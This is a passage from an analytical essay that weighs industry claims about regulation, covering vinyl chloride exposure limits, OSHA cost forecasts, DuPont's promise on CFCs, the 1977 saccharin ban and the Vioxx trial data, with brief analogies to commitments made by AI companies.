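In June the *Wall Street Journal* mentioned a Dow plant in Michigan where average exposure the year before had generally been below 10 ppm. Some PVC makers were still sending workers into reactors to scrape the walls, while others already used machinery or high-pressure water. The industry said it lost 5% of its product to leaks. At 1974 prices and output, the lost product was worth about $19 million a year, so plugging leaks would pay for part of the cost of lowering exposure.

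An observer who looked for a neutral opinion would have been misled. Snell, which was working for the government, agreed with the industry that PVC plants probably could not get below an average of 10 to 15 ppm. But it had gathered its information mainly by visiting plants and companies, so it was partly repeating what they believed. OSHA also refused to let the companies cross-examine Snell's staff. Firestone complained about this with good reason, even though Snell's conclusion helped its case. The Office of Technology Assessment later noted that neither Snell's estimates nor the industry's had faced much public review.

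OSHA turned out to be right that plants could meet the limit, but it had little evidence for this at the time. No plant had yet reached 1 ppm, and OSHA admitted that everyone's projections, including those of the labor unions that thought the limit attainable, were "essentially conjectural". *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld*, in Environmental Law Reporter, observed that the judges who upheld the limit had treated feasibility "almost cursorily".

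Some of the industry's critics also made poor predictions. Irving Selikoff, a physician who studied workplace disease, correctly told Time (*Of Mice and Men*) that the 1 ppm limit was feasible. But *Regulatory status of polyvinyl chloride, 1980*, an article sympathetic to the industry, lists him among those who had predicted an epidemic of cancer from vinyl chloride, and says none had appeared after six years. Six years is a short time for a cancer that can follow decades of exposure, and the limit itself would have prevented some cases, so the lack of an epidemic by then proves less than the article suggests.

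### Was vinyl chloride typical?

The Office of Technology Assessment studied eight OSHA rules and compared their results with forecasts by OSHA or its consultants, not with forecasts by the industries.

| Rule and industry studied | Forecast cost | Actual cost | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride, 1974 (gas and PVC makers) | About $1 billion in total | $228–278 million | Compliance was easier than expected |
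| Cotton dust, 1978 (textile mills) | $280 million a year | $83 million a year | Mills modernized to meet foreign competition |
| Lead, 1978 (smelters that recycle scrap) | $150 million in capital | $20 million at most | Smelters left out most of the required controls |
| Ethylene oxide, 1984 (hospitals) | $24 million a year | Somewhat more | Many hospitals went well below the limit |
| Formaldehyde, 1987 (foundries) | $11 million a year | $6 million a year | Foundries switched to different resins |
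| Grain dust, 1987 (elevators and mills) | $41–69 million a year | Unknown | Too little data |
| Power presses, 1988 (manufacturers) | $49–77 million a year | Almost nothing | Nobody would certify the new equipment |
| Window-cleaning and repair platforms, 1989 (tall buildings) | Net saving of $1.7 million a year | From a $0.6 million saving to a $0.4 million cost | Builders put up fewer towers |

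In three of the eight cases, an industry complied for much less than forecast. One reason is that OSHA had to convince judges that a rule was feasible, so it based its estimates on familiar equipment such as extra ventilation, while companies were free to find something cheaper. The foundries, for example, used low-formaldehyde resins that were already on the market when OSHA wrote its estimate.

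The lead smelters also spent far less than the forecast, but only because they didn't comply with the rule. In 1994 most of their plants still exceeded even the old limit, which was four times as high as the new one. Only one American smelter used the new smelting technology that OSHA had counted on, and it went bankrupt. The industry's warnings about this rule were much more accurate.

A larger study, *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000), found the same pattern when it compared forecasts with later assessments for 28 rules. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for three. But for OSHA and EPA rules, forecasts of unit costs, such as the cost of removing a ton of pollution, were often accurate, and when wrong, they were too high about as often as too low.

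The difference arises because total cost is unit cost multiplied by quantity. Suppose a regulator expects 100 plants to install a $1 million filter, and only 60 do. The total is $60 million instead of $100 million, even though the regulator had the price right. The public also gets less protection than it expected. Harrington and colleagues traced the errors in quantity partly to incomplete compliance and partly to mistakes about conditions before the rule. Where unit costs were lower than predicted, unexpected innovation was an important cause, especially under rules that used economic incentives.

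Most of these forecasts came from regulators. If officials with no profits at stake also overestimate costs, a company's overestimate doesn't prove bad faith. But the pattern of overestimates is still a reason to expect the true cost to be lower than a company predicts.

They can also point out that regulators often soften a rule before adopting it, so a warning about the first version may have been correct. OSHA rejected a stricter cotton dust limit for yarn mills as infeasible, and later research supported that decision. For vinyl chloride, this defense helps Hooker and Tenneco a little, since they were talking about "no detectable level", but not Firestone and Union Carbide, which said much the same about the final rule.

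The cases are also not a random sample. The Office of Technology Assessment admitted this, but argued that it had chosen unusually contentious and costly rules, where industry's fears should have been most justified. That is reasonable, but it included vinyl chloride and cotton dust partly because they were "classic cases" that others had already studied, and vinyl chloride is a classic largely because the industry's prediction failed badly. Later restatements may add little independent evidence. For example, Ruth Ruttenberg and Associates (2002) argued to the White House budget office that agencies overestimate costs, but the same consultancy had worked on the 1995 study.

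### What a warning of ruin is worth beforehand

Six of the eight OSHA rules mainly tightened requirements. Industry representatives argued that complying with any of the six would be unworkable, but it proved workable for five. The warning was therefore as common when companies could comply as when they couldn't, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The sample is tiny, and it leaves out rules to which industry didn't object, so the true ratio is probably somewhat higher. An observer should still give little weight to a bare claim that a rule is impossible to meet, and more to details such as Goodrich's exposure figures.

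A prediction that a rule will be infeasible can be checked, whether it concerns a chemical plant or an AI law, but usually only after the rule is in force. The evidence can also arrive too late to affect the decision. In 1984 OSHA decided against a limit of 0.1 ppm for ethylene oxide because instruments could not measure such low levels reliably. That was true at the time, but better instruments appeared soon afterward. If the regulator gives way, the prediction may never be tested. OSHA considered making grain elevators clean up dust once it was a sixty-fourth of an inch deep, decided that this was infeasible, and settled on an eighth of an inch. Because elevators only had to meet the looser standard, their experience could not show whether OSHA had been right to drop the stricter one.

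## DuPont's promise to stop making CFCs

In 1975 the chemical company DuPont publicly described the kind of evidence that would make it give up a major product, the gases called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). This was more useful to observers than the vinyl chloride makers' predictions of what a restriction would do to them. In 1988 DuPont announced that it would give up CFCs, nine days after a scientific report and 20 days after its chairman had refused to. People still disagree about whether DuPont kept its word, partly because the promise was so vague.

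### How CFCs destroy ozone

CFCs consist of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. They don't burn, have low toxicity and react with almost nothing, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and spray cans. In the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997).

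In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the atmosphere. In 1974 two chemists in California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, worked out what would happen to them. Because almost nothing breaks CFCs down near the ground, they drift up to the stratosphere. Ozone there, a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule, absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light. The light at that height is strong enough to knock a chlorine atom off a CFC molecule, which starts two reactions:

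Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone, leaving ordinary oxygen and chlorine monoxide (ClO). The ClO then reacts with a loose oxygen atom, which frees the chlorine to break down more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules this way. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and more people get skin cancer. In 1974, Science News' *Freon* reported Rowland's forecast that a tenth of the ozone layer would be gone within 50 years if CFC production kept growing by 9% a year.

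At this stage the argument against CFCs was a prediction from chemistry, and nobody had measured any loss of ozone, so DuPont had a fair case for wanting more research.

### The promise of June 1975

In a New York Times advertisement on June 30, 1975, DuPont said it was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" if "reputable evidence" showed that "some fluorocarbons cause a health hazard" by depleting ozone. The quotation comes from *Du Pont* (Greenpeace, 1997), which was part of a campaign against the company, but DuPont's chairman reaffirmed the commitment in 1988. Maxwell and Briscoe quote another version from 1975, in which DuPont would stop if credible research showed "a significant threat to health or the environment".

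These versions differ on whether the threat had to be significant and whether harm to crops or sea life would count. DuPont did not explain in either version who would decide what was "reputable" or "credible", how much ozone loss would be a hazard, whether a predicted loss would be enough, or how quickly production would end. Greenpeace also reports that two weeks after the advertisement, a trade magazine quoted DuPont's chairman calling the theory "a science fiction tale". If that is accurate, the person with the most say over what counted as reputable evidence had already rejected the theory.

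DuPont and other companies paid for academic research on the theory through the Manufacturing Chemists Association, the industry body that had kept quiet about vinyl chloride two years earlier. DuPont told Congress and regulators that they could safely wait two or three years for answers. It also warned that industries relying on CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans.

The government made a conditional commitment of its own that month. A task force set up by the Council on Environmental Quality and Federal Council for Science and Technology (1975) recommended restricting CFCs if a coming study by the National Academy of Sciences confirmed its assessment. Unlike DuPont, the task force had specified both who would judge the evidence and in which report. The academy published its study in September 1976, and the head of the EPA, Train (1976), said in *Statement at a Public Meeting on Chlorofluorocarbons*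 that it confirmed the prediction. In March 1978 the EPA and two other agencies banned CFCs as aerosol propellants (EPA, *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)*, 1993), but DuPont went on making them for other uses.

### From the aerosol ban to the Montreal Protocol

Aerosols had used about half of the CFCs made in the United States, so the ban left American producers with more plants than they needed. For more than a decade they couldn't raise prices faster than inflation.

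In 1979 DuPont said that "no ozone depletion has ever been detected". This suggested that it was waiting for a measured loss, a condition it had not stated in 1975. The academy then forecast an eventual loss of 16%, and in 1980 the EPA proposed extending its controls beyond aerosols. DuPont helped organize a trade association, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to resist the proposal. The academy's next reports, in 1982 and 1983, cut the forecast to between 2% and 4%, which made DuPont's caution look more reasonable.

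In 1985 British scientists reported that a hole was opening in the ozone layer over Antarctica every spring. Nobody had predicted it, and researchers disagreed about whether CFCs or natural processes were responsible. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joseph Steed and Mac McFarland, reviewed the evidence. CFC production was growing again, and they found that continued growth would significantly reduce ozone in almost every scenario they tested.

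That September, DuPont endorsed worldwide limits on CFC emissions in a statement by the director of its Freon division. It still saw no immediate hazard at current levels, but it now said that resolving the key uncertainties "could take decades" and treated that uncertainty as a reason to act, after ten years of citing it as a reason to wait. DuPont said there had been time to study the problem because total production had stayed below the 1974 peak through 1983, but renewed growth had changed that.

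NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior* offers a less flattering explanation. NRDC, an environmental group, had sued the EPA, which agreed in a settlement to decide by 1986 whether to restrict American production. Without a treaty, American companies might have faced rules that their foreign rivals escaped. In September 1987 the United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve production of the main CFCs by 1998.

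### March 1988

Soon after the signing, scientists flying through the Antarctic ozone hole reported finding chlorine monoxide, the compound in Molina and Rowland's reactions. Early in 1988, *Science* published *Global Trends in Total Ozone*, a satellite study that found ozone losses worldwide, about twice as large as the estimated uncertainty. Three senators then wrote to remind DuPont of its promise.

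The chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on March 4 that DuPont stood by its commitment but that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". He added that there was "no available measure of the contribution of CFCs to any observed ozone change". That claim is hard to reconcile with the Antarctic flights. It was stronger for the rest of the world, because the satellites' instruments deteriorated with age. The Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists then reviewing all the measurements, concluded in its report, available from NOAA, that the satellite data alone could not give a reliable trend.

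The panel released its main findings on March 15, the day after the Senate unanimously approved the Montreal Protocol. NASA had organized the review, which involved more than 100 scientists. Ozone over the northern hemisphere had fallen by 1.7% to 3% since 1969, and by up to 6% in winter. Models had predicted losses of this kind only in the long term.

McFarland, a DuPont scientist, had been the panel's only member from industry. He probably knew much of what the panel would report when Heckert signed his letter, though this doesn't show that Heckert knew. Once the findings were public, McFarland and Steed recommended that DuPont cut back production, and senior managers agreed within a week.

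DuPont announced on March 24 that it would aim for "an orderly transition to the total phase-out" of the most damaging CFCs. The company gave no end date, as the Los Angeles Times noted in *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* (1988), but hoped to have substitutes for refrigeration within five years. Glas, the head of the Freon division, later put the phase-out at the turn of the century in *Du Pont's position on CFCs*. DuPont officials said the senators' letter had not influenced them. They visited several senators to explain the new policy, but not Robert Stafford, who had instigated the letter.

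### Evidence or profit

Glas said DuPont had followed the science, and another DuPont executive told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision. The dates support DuPont's account, because the published evidence changed between March 4 and March 24, too short a time for the CFC market to have changed much.

Maxwell and Briscoe think DuPont made the real decision in 1986, for commercial reasons. The two main CFCs had become barely profitable, while DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, with few companies able to make them. Customers would not pay those prices while they could still buy CFCs, so DuPont needed governments to restrict CFCs. On this view, the timing in March 1988 is weaker evidence of DuPont's motives than it seems. Its managers knew that the panel's findings would bring stricter regulation, so even a company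 that cared only about profit might have reversed itself in the same week.

The history of DuPont's research on substitutes should help decide between these accounts. The spending figures below come from Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*.

| Period | Evidence against CFCs | Pressure from regulators | DuPont's research on substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–1980 | Academy supports the theory, later forecasts a 16% loss | Aerosol ban, then a proposal to go further | About $70 million |
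| Early 1980s | Forecast falls to 2–4% | Reagan administration opposes wider controls | Funding withdrawn |
| 1986–1987 | Ozone hole found, cause disputed at first | EPA decision due, treaty talks | Revived in 1986 |
| 1988–1989 | Panel finds losses over the northern hemisphere | Governments discuss a full phase-out | Over $30 million, then over $45 million |

The evidence and the regulatory pressure rose and fell together, so the spending fits both accounts. DuPont's own explanation points toward the commercial one. In its 1986 statement, the company said neither the market nor regulation had given it an incentive to commercialize substitutes, and it did not mention the lower forecasts as a reason.

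Falkner makes a more informative comparison, between DuPont and the industries that used CFCs. Most of those industries saw the same panel report and continued to insist that the Montreal Protocol was strict enough. They faced the costs of switching and had no substitutes to sell. DuPont could have taken the same position, because the panel had not conclusively proved that CFCs caused the ozone losses and had not recommended a policy.

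Some people suggest that DuPont already had substitutes ready, as its European competitors suspected in 1986. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) tested this by counting patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 possible substitutes. There were few before 1987, and the number was not growing. If companies had been hiding finished inventions, patents should have jumped as soon as the Montreal Protocol was signed that year. Instead they climbed gradually, and the increase became statistically significant only in 1989.

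DuPont was probably betting on substitutes that it still had to develop. The bet only partly succeeded. Electronics companies, which bought the most profitable of DuPont's remaining CFCs, switched to water-based cleaning or stopped needing to clean their circuit boards. Congress also taxed windfall profits from CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes.

DuPont's position on timing also shifted as its substitutes got closer to market. In January 1990 it testified that ending CFC production by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project. In 1991 its executives encouraged the EPA to speed up the timetable, and the government then chose the end of 1995 as the deadline. New measurements from the Arctic had come out in between, so here too the evidence and DuPont's interests both favored a faster phaseout.

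The panel's report probably determined when DuPont decided to stop making CFCs, and the prospect of selling substitutes made the decision affordable. The March 1988 decision is therefore a weak test of DuPont's promise. The same report in 1982 would have been a harder test, because DuPont had by then stopped working on substitutes and no treaty was expected soon.

### Four conditions for an informative promise

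A promise to stop tells observers something only if a company that privately expects bad news would be reluctant to make it. Let B be what the company gains by promising, such as goodwill or a delay in regulation. Let V be what it would lose by stopping, p the chance it privately gives to damning evidence turning up, and e the chance that it would then really have to stop. The promise is worth making if

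B > p × e × V

Suppose B is 30 and V is 100. If the promise is certain to bind (e = 1), a company that puts p at 10% expects to lose 10, which is less than B, so it makes the promise. A company that puts p at 80% expects to lose 80 and stays silent, so observers can learn from who promises. If the wording is so loose that e is only 20%, the expected losses fall to 2 and 16. Both companies then promise, and observers can't use the promise to tell them apart. To deter the company that puts p at 80%, e must be above 37.5%.

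DuPont's wording kept e low. Four additions would have raised it:

- A named measurement. DuPont could have chosen the academy's forecast of ozone loss or the loss that instruments had recorded. The academy supported the theory in 1976, but the panel did not report its measured losses until 1988, so this choice alone could have moved the date by about 12 years.
- A threshold. Any loss of ozone adds some risk of skin cancer, and without a number DuPont could always call the risk too small to be a hazard.
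- A judge other than the company. The academy was available, and the government's task force had already chosen it.
- A deadline, both for reviewing the evidence and for stopping. DuPont asked for two or three years in 1975 and was talking about decades in 1986. Its promise had no date on which anyone could say that the time for research had run out.

A company can object that a precise trigger may force it to act by mistake. If DuPont had promised to stop making CFCs once the National Academy of Sciences forecast an ozone loss of more than 5%, the promise would have taken effect by 1980. Stopping would have looked foolish in 1983, when the forecast was 2–4%, and wise in 1988. A trigger based on a measured loss of 1% would have avoided that apparent mistake, but CFCs stay in the atmosphere so long that the damage continues well after production ends. An honest company could have defended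 either trigger, and the same is true of AI companies that promise to act if their models become dangerous. Observers need the company to commit to one trigger before the results come in.

DuPont's promise was loose, but it still had some effect. Three senators quoted it back to the company, and Heckert had to argue in writing that the evidence fell short. Eleven days later the panel published findings that anyone could compare with his letter.

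## The proposed saccharin ban of 1977

On March 9, 1977, the FDA said it would ban the artificial sweetener saccharin from food because it caused bladder cancer in rats. The diet food industry replied that saccharin was safe for people, and later research supported that claim. But the argument the industry emphasized most in public was a bad one, because it could equally have been made for a sweetener that did cause cancer.

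Saccharin is about 350 times as sweet as sugar, and Americans consumed it mostly in diet soft drinks. According to American Heritage's *The FDA Targets Saccharine* (2025), it had been the only artificial sweetener on the American market since 1969, when the FDA banned cyclamate.

### The Canadian rats

Two American experiments had already linked saccharin to bladder tumors. At the Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation, 7 of 15 male rats fed a diet of 5% saccharin developed tumors. In the FDA's study, 7 of 23 developed them on a diet of 7.5% saccharin. But the saccharin contained traces of an impurity, orthotoluenesulfonamide (OTS), that might have caused the tumors. In 1974 the National Academy of Sciences concluded that it was still unclear whether saccharin itself was the cause.

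A Canadian government study, begun that year, tested saccharin and OTS separately. Researchers fed 50 male and 50 female rats a diet of 5% saccharin with almost no OTS, and gave other groups OTS alone. They then bred the rats and kept the offspring on the same diets, so the second generation was exposed from conception until death.

*Saccharin and Its Salts* (1977), FDA's formal proposal for the ban, reports that seven males and no females in the first generation on saccharin had bladder tumors, as did 12 males and two females in the second. In total, 21 of 200 rats on saccharin had tumors, compared with one of 100 that received neither saccharin nor the impurity OTS. If saccharin had no effect, one or none of the 22 tumors would occur in the comparison group by chance only about once in 800 times. OTS did not significantly increase tumors, so it didn't explain the earlier results.

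To estimate the risk to people, the FDA started with the second-generation males, the most sensitive group. Of these, 24% had tumors, and the true rate could plausibly have been as high as 36%. Someone weighing 60 kilograms who has one large diet drink a day takes in about 2.5 milligrams of saccharin per kilogram of body weight, while the rats had 2,500. The FDA assumed that people are as sensitive as rats and that a thousandth of the dose carries a thousandth of the risk:

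36% × (2.5 / 2,500) = 0.036%

The FDA estimated that one saccharin-sweetened drink a day could add about 4 in 10,000 to a person's lifetime risk of bladder cancer. If every American drank that much, there could be 1,200 extra cases a year, on top of about 30,000. The FDA chose a method that would overstate the risk rather than understate it, and gave the range as zero to 1,200 extra cases.

Studies of people had found no increase in bladder cancer among saccharin users, but they were too small to rule out a small one. One could have detected an 80% increase, whereas 1,200 extra cases would be an increase of 4%.

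### What the Delaney clause required

A 1958 law included a clause, named after Representative James Delaney, that no food additive "shall be deemed to be safe if it is found to induce cancer" in people or animals. The clause made no exception for tiny risks. Time reported that the FDA therefore had no choice.

If the clause had been the only reason for the proposed ban, the proposal would have given observers almost no information about how dangerous saccharin was, because the FDA would have had to ban any carcinogen, however small the risk. The agency agreed that the clause bound it, but said it would have banned saccharin anyway under the general rule that additives must be safe. It had relied on the clause only twice before, both times for minor substances.

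The general rule didn't let the FDA consider an additive's benefits either. As a partial remedy, the agency offered to consider saccharin as a nonprescription drug, with a cancer warning, if manufacturers could show that it was medically effective.

### Eight hundred cans a day

The Calorie Control Council, the diet industry's trade association, hired Hill & Knowlton, the public relations firm that had run the tobacco companies' research committee. The council spent nearly $1 million in less than a month. In newspaper advertisements, it urged readers to write to Congress and said the ban rested on a single unfinished test in which rats consumed the human equivalent of more than 1,250 drinks a day. Most newspapers put the figure at 800. The FDA's acting commissioner had given that number when he announced the ban, to try to reassure the public.

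The comparison was roughly accurate, but it left out why researchers use high doses. Suppose an additive causes cancer in one person in 10,000. That is 20,000 people in a country of 200 million, but a test on 100 equally sensitive rats at an ordinary dose would show no extra tumors 99% of the time. Researchers therefore give a small number of animals a very large dose and scale the result down. The FDA had already divided by 1,000 to reach its estimate, so the number of drinks was no reason to reject it.

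Not everything causes cancer in large enough doses. The FDA cited a study in which researchers gave mice the highest tolerable doses of 120 pesticides and industrial chemicals, and only 11 clearly caused tumors.

A company can make the same joke about almost any carcinogen. In the study that first linked vinyl chloride to cancer, rats breathed 60 times the legal limit, and the chemical killed workers too. The joke is therefore about as likely when a substance causes cancer as when it doesn't, which means its likelihood ratio is close to 1. The advertisements also wrongly implied that the case rested on one test, since the Canadian study was the third to find bladder tumors.

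The industry had better arguments. The FDA had only assumed that rats and people were equally sensitive, and the evidence came from one species, one organ and very high doses. The ban would also have deprived diabetics and dieters of the only sweetener of its kind. Nobody had tested whether saccharin improved their health, but many of them clearly valued it, and the law gave that no weight. *GRAS Substances*, published by FEMA, the flavor industry's trade association, correctly noted that the academy had not found the two American studies conclusive, but the Canadian study had since addressed the academy's main doubt.

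Observers had good reason to give the soft drink companies' protest little weight, because it depended more on whether the companies had a substitute than on the science. They had accepted the 1969 cyclamate ban with little complaint and switched to saccharin. In 1977 the evidence against saccharin was stronger than the evidence against cyclamate had been, but the companies had nothing to switch to, and they fought the proposed ban.

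Supporters of the ban overstated their case too. Science for the People's *Sack Saccharin—Defend Delaney*, an activist article, correctly explained why animal tests use high doses, but then said that the Canadian results "predict 1200 cancer cases per year" at current levels of use. The FDA's figure was an upper limit, calculated as if everyone in the country had a diet drink every day.

Congress sided mostly with the industry. The *Saccharin Study and Labeling Act*, which became law in November 1977, barred the FDA for 18 months from restricting saccharin on the basis of existing studies. It ordered more research and required a label stating that saccharin "has been determined to cause cancer in laboratory animals". It let the health department change or remove the label as knowledge improved. Congress repeatedly extended the moratorium, and the FDA withdrew its proposal in 1991.

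### Why the rats got tumors

Researchers eventually worked out a likely explanation, which *Lack of Genotoxic and Carcinogenic Potential for Nonsugar Sweeteners*, a 2025 review, describes:

1. A rat eats a large amount of sodium saccharin, the form that causes the tumors, and the saccharin binds to proteins in its urine.
2. A solid containing calcium phosphate forms in the urine, along with crystals.
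3. These scrape the lining of the bladder.
4. The lining's cells multiply to repair the damage. Over a rat's lifetime the extra cell division gives tumors more chances to start.

Sodium saccharin causes bladder tumors without reacting directly with DNA. It does so only in rats, and only if they start eating it within about 30 days of birth. The acid form and calcium salt of saccharin do not cause tumors, which is hard to explain if the sweetener itself is the carcinogen. In *Response of the rat to saccharin*, Chowaniec and Hicks (1979) found that the bladder lining thickened in rats of both sexes, which looks like the fourth step. Very few of the rats developed tumors, and all of those were males on the higher dose.

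If this explanation is right, both of the FDA's main assumptions fail. A dose too small to produce the crystals should carry no risk, rather than a proportionally smaller one. *Safety and efficacy of sodium saccharin when used as a feed flavour* reports that a diet of 1% saccharin, 200 times the dose in one diet drink a day, had no relevant toxic effect on rats. The rat results also can't simply be scaled up to people, because human urine has a different composition. For that reason, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) concluded in 1999 that the tumors were not relevant to humans, according to OEHHA, a California state health agency.

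There was a sound objection to the high doses, but it depended on evidence that the 1977 advertisements didn't have. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, say that nobody could have known then that the rat tumors were irrelevant to people. This is fair, although the FDA had already raised the right question in its proposal. It noted that its own earlier study had not tested saccharin without sodium, and called this "an important issue". It also discussed whether bladder stones could cause the tumors. The Canadian researchers had looked for stones and crystals and found no clear connection with saccharin. A careful reader of the proposal could have seen why the danger to people was uncertain, but could not have shown that there was none.

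The later human evidence is reassuring but isn't conclusive on its own. An international expert committee found no sign that saccharin increased bladder cancer in people, according to *Re‐evaluation of saccharin and its sodium, potassium and calcium salts*, a 2024 European review. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group that still advises people to avoid saccharin, points to a National Cancer Institute study that linked artificial sweeteners to bladder cancer, but concedes that other human studies found no such risk. Since a 4% increase is very hard to detect in people, most of the case for saccharin's safety depends on the explanation of the rat tumors.

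### Off the list in 2000

In 1981 the federal government listed saccharin as "reasonably anticipated" to cause cancer in people. In 1996 the health department changed its criteria so that reviewers could consider how a substance causes tumors, as well as the results of standard rodent tests. The National Institutes of Health reported in 1997 that the Calorie Control Council had asked for saccharin's removal from the list after this change.

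A rule change that helps one side deserves scrutiny, as the EPA's switch of confidence intervals did. But the new criteria applied to every substance, and reviewers needed them to properly weigh the best evidence about saccharin.

Experts still disagreed about whether to remove saccharin from the list. Two groups of government scientists favored removal, but an advisory board rejected their advice, according to CancerNetwork's *Panel Says to Keep Saccharin an ‘Anticipated’ Carcinogen*. Center for Science in the Public Interest's *Saccharin Should Not Have Been Delisted* gives the vote as 4 to 3. ACSH, a science advocacy group with diet industry support, called the original listing "junk science". ACSH's conclusion about saccharin was sound by then, but much of the evidence for it had not existed in 1981.

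The U.S. government removed saccharin from its list of carcinogens in May 2000 because the rat results did not apply to people. The same report added secondhand smoke to the known causes of cancer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Saccharin Deleted From U.S. List of Carcinogens*. Later that year, President Clinton signed a law ending the warning label, according to KUNC's *Saccharin Sweet Now Comes Without Hazardous Baggage* (2010). Canada, whose study had prompted the proposed ban, allowed saccharin in a range of foods again in 2014, Health Canada reports.

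### How common are false alarms?

People who think regulators are too cautious often cite saccharin. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) checked how many such examples were really false alarms. They collected 88 alleged cases from published criticism and interviews. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist.

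Only four cases passed. The table counts the verdicts in the full list that Hansen and Tickner later published.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | Measles vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
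| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The saccharin ban never took effect, so saccharin qualified because of its warning label. Another of the four cases was the FDA's long reluctance to approve irradiated food. The other two were the 1976 swine flu vaccination program and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned. Neither restricted a company's product, so only two of the 88 cases resemble the dispute between saccharin's makers and the FDA.

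The number of false alarms is small in large part because the definition requires high confidence that something is harmless, which is hard to reach. Hansen and Tickner note that IARC had placed only one substance in its "probably not carcinogenic" category. Even saccharin isn't in that category, because IARC calls it "not classifiable". Cyclamate, banned since 1969, counts as unsettled. Of the 32 cases that the researchers judged to be either real risks or false alarms, one in eight was a false alarm. If every unsettled case also proved to be a false alarm, the share would be 36 of 64, or 56%.

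Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that some of the "real" risks were doubtful too. Cox argued that Hansen and colleagues sometimes treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as facts, and statistical associations as proof of cause. For example, anyone who took the FDA's upper limit of 1,200 cases as the true figure would have called saccharin a real risk. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that such judgments are partly subjective but stand by their main finding.

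Their conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between" is stronger than the count supports. The 88 cases are complaints that critics chose to make, not a sample of restrictions. Some of those complaints were about real dangers, such as ozone depletion and the link between secondhand smoke and lung cancer, and including them makes false alarms look rarer. The count also misses false alarms that nobody noticed. It is a good reason to check any example that a critic of regulation offers. But to learn how often restrictions prove unnecessary, researchers would need a random sample of restrictions, including those that no company disputed.

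## Vioxx, Avandia and Chantix: drug warnings tested by later evidence

Researchers can test the risks of prescription drugs more directly than they could test saccharin's cancer risk, which would have required randomly assigning thousands of people to eat it for decades. In a randomized trial, chance decides which patients get the drug and which get something else, so a clear difference between the groups probably comes from the treatments. Such trials tested three disputes over drug warnings. Merck was wrong about its painkiller Vioxx, and Pfizer was largely right about Chantix, a pill that helps people stop smoking. The dispute over GlaxoSmithKline's diabetes drug Avandia was never clearly resolved.

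### Vioxx: twenty heart attacks against four

Merck won approval to sell Vioxx (rofecoxib) in the United States in May 1999. Older painkillers such as naproxen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 reduces pain and inflammation, but blocking COX-1 can cause ulcers and bleeding. Vioxx mainly blocks COX-2, so Merck expected it to harm the stomach less.

The VIGOR trial confirmed this. Bombardier, Laine and colleagues gave 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis either naproxen or twice the highest dose of Vioxx approved for long-term use. They reported in *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* that over about nine months, 56 people on Vioxx had serious stomach problems, compared with 121 on naproxen. But 0.4% of the Vioxx group had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of the naproxen group.

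The paper presented this as a lower rate with naproxen rather than a higher rate with Vioxx. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. This was plausible because clots cause most heart attacks, and naproxen, like aspirin, blocks COX-1, which helps blood to clot. There was also good reason to suspect Vioxx. *Eicosanoids, prostacyclin and cyclooxygenase in the cardiovascular system* notes that drugs of this type had already been found to lower signs of prostacyclin, a substance that protects blood vessels.

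Outsiders could at least ask whether naproxen protected the heart enough to explain the difference between the two drugs. Updated figures that the FDA made public in 2001 showed 20 heart attacks among patients on Vioxx and four among those on naproxen. If Vioxx was harmless, naproxen had apparently prevented four in five heart attacks, whereas aspirin prevents perhaps a quarter to a third.

Suppose naproxen prevents 30% of heart attacks and Vioxx does nothing. Each heart attack in the trial then has a 59% chance of being in the Vioxx group, and exactly 20 of 24 will be there about 0.75% of the time. Now suppose that Vioxx doubles the risk and naproxen does nothing. The chance for each heart attack is 67%, and 20 of 24 will be in the Vioxx group about 4% of the time. The likelihood ratio is about 5 in favor of harm, which would take an observer from 50% to 84%. (Both effects could also be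 real, and that combination fits the numbers better than either alone.)

### The three missing heart attacks

The published percentages reflected only 17 of the 20 heart attacks on Vioxx. When the journal's editors learned of the other three in 2001, they assumed that these had happened too late for the paper. Lawsuits against Merck later produced a memo from July 2000. *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) reported that, according to the memo, at least two of the Vioxx paper's authors had known about all three heart attacks four and a half months before publication. The editors also found that someone had deleted other data on heart problems two days before the manuscript was first submitted. The Vioxx paper's authors later replied that the three heart attacks fell after a cutoff date set in advance.

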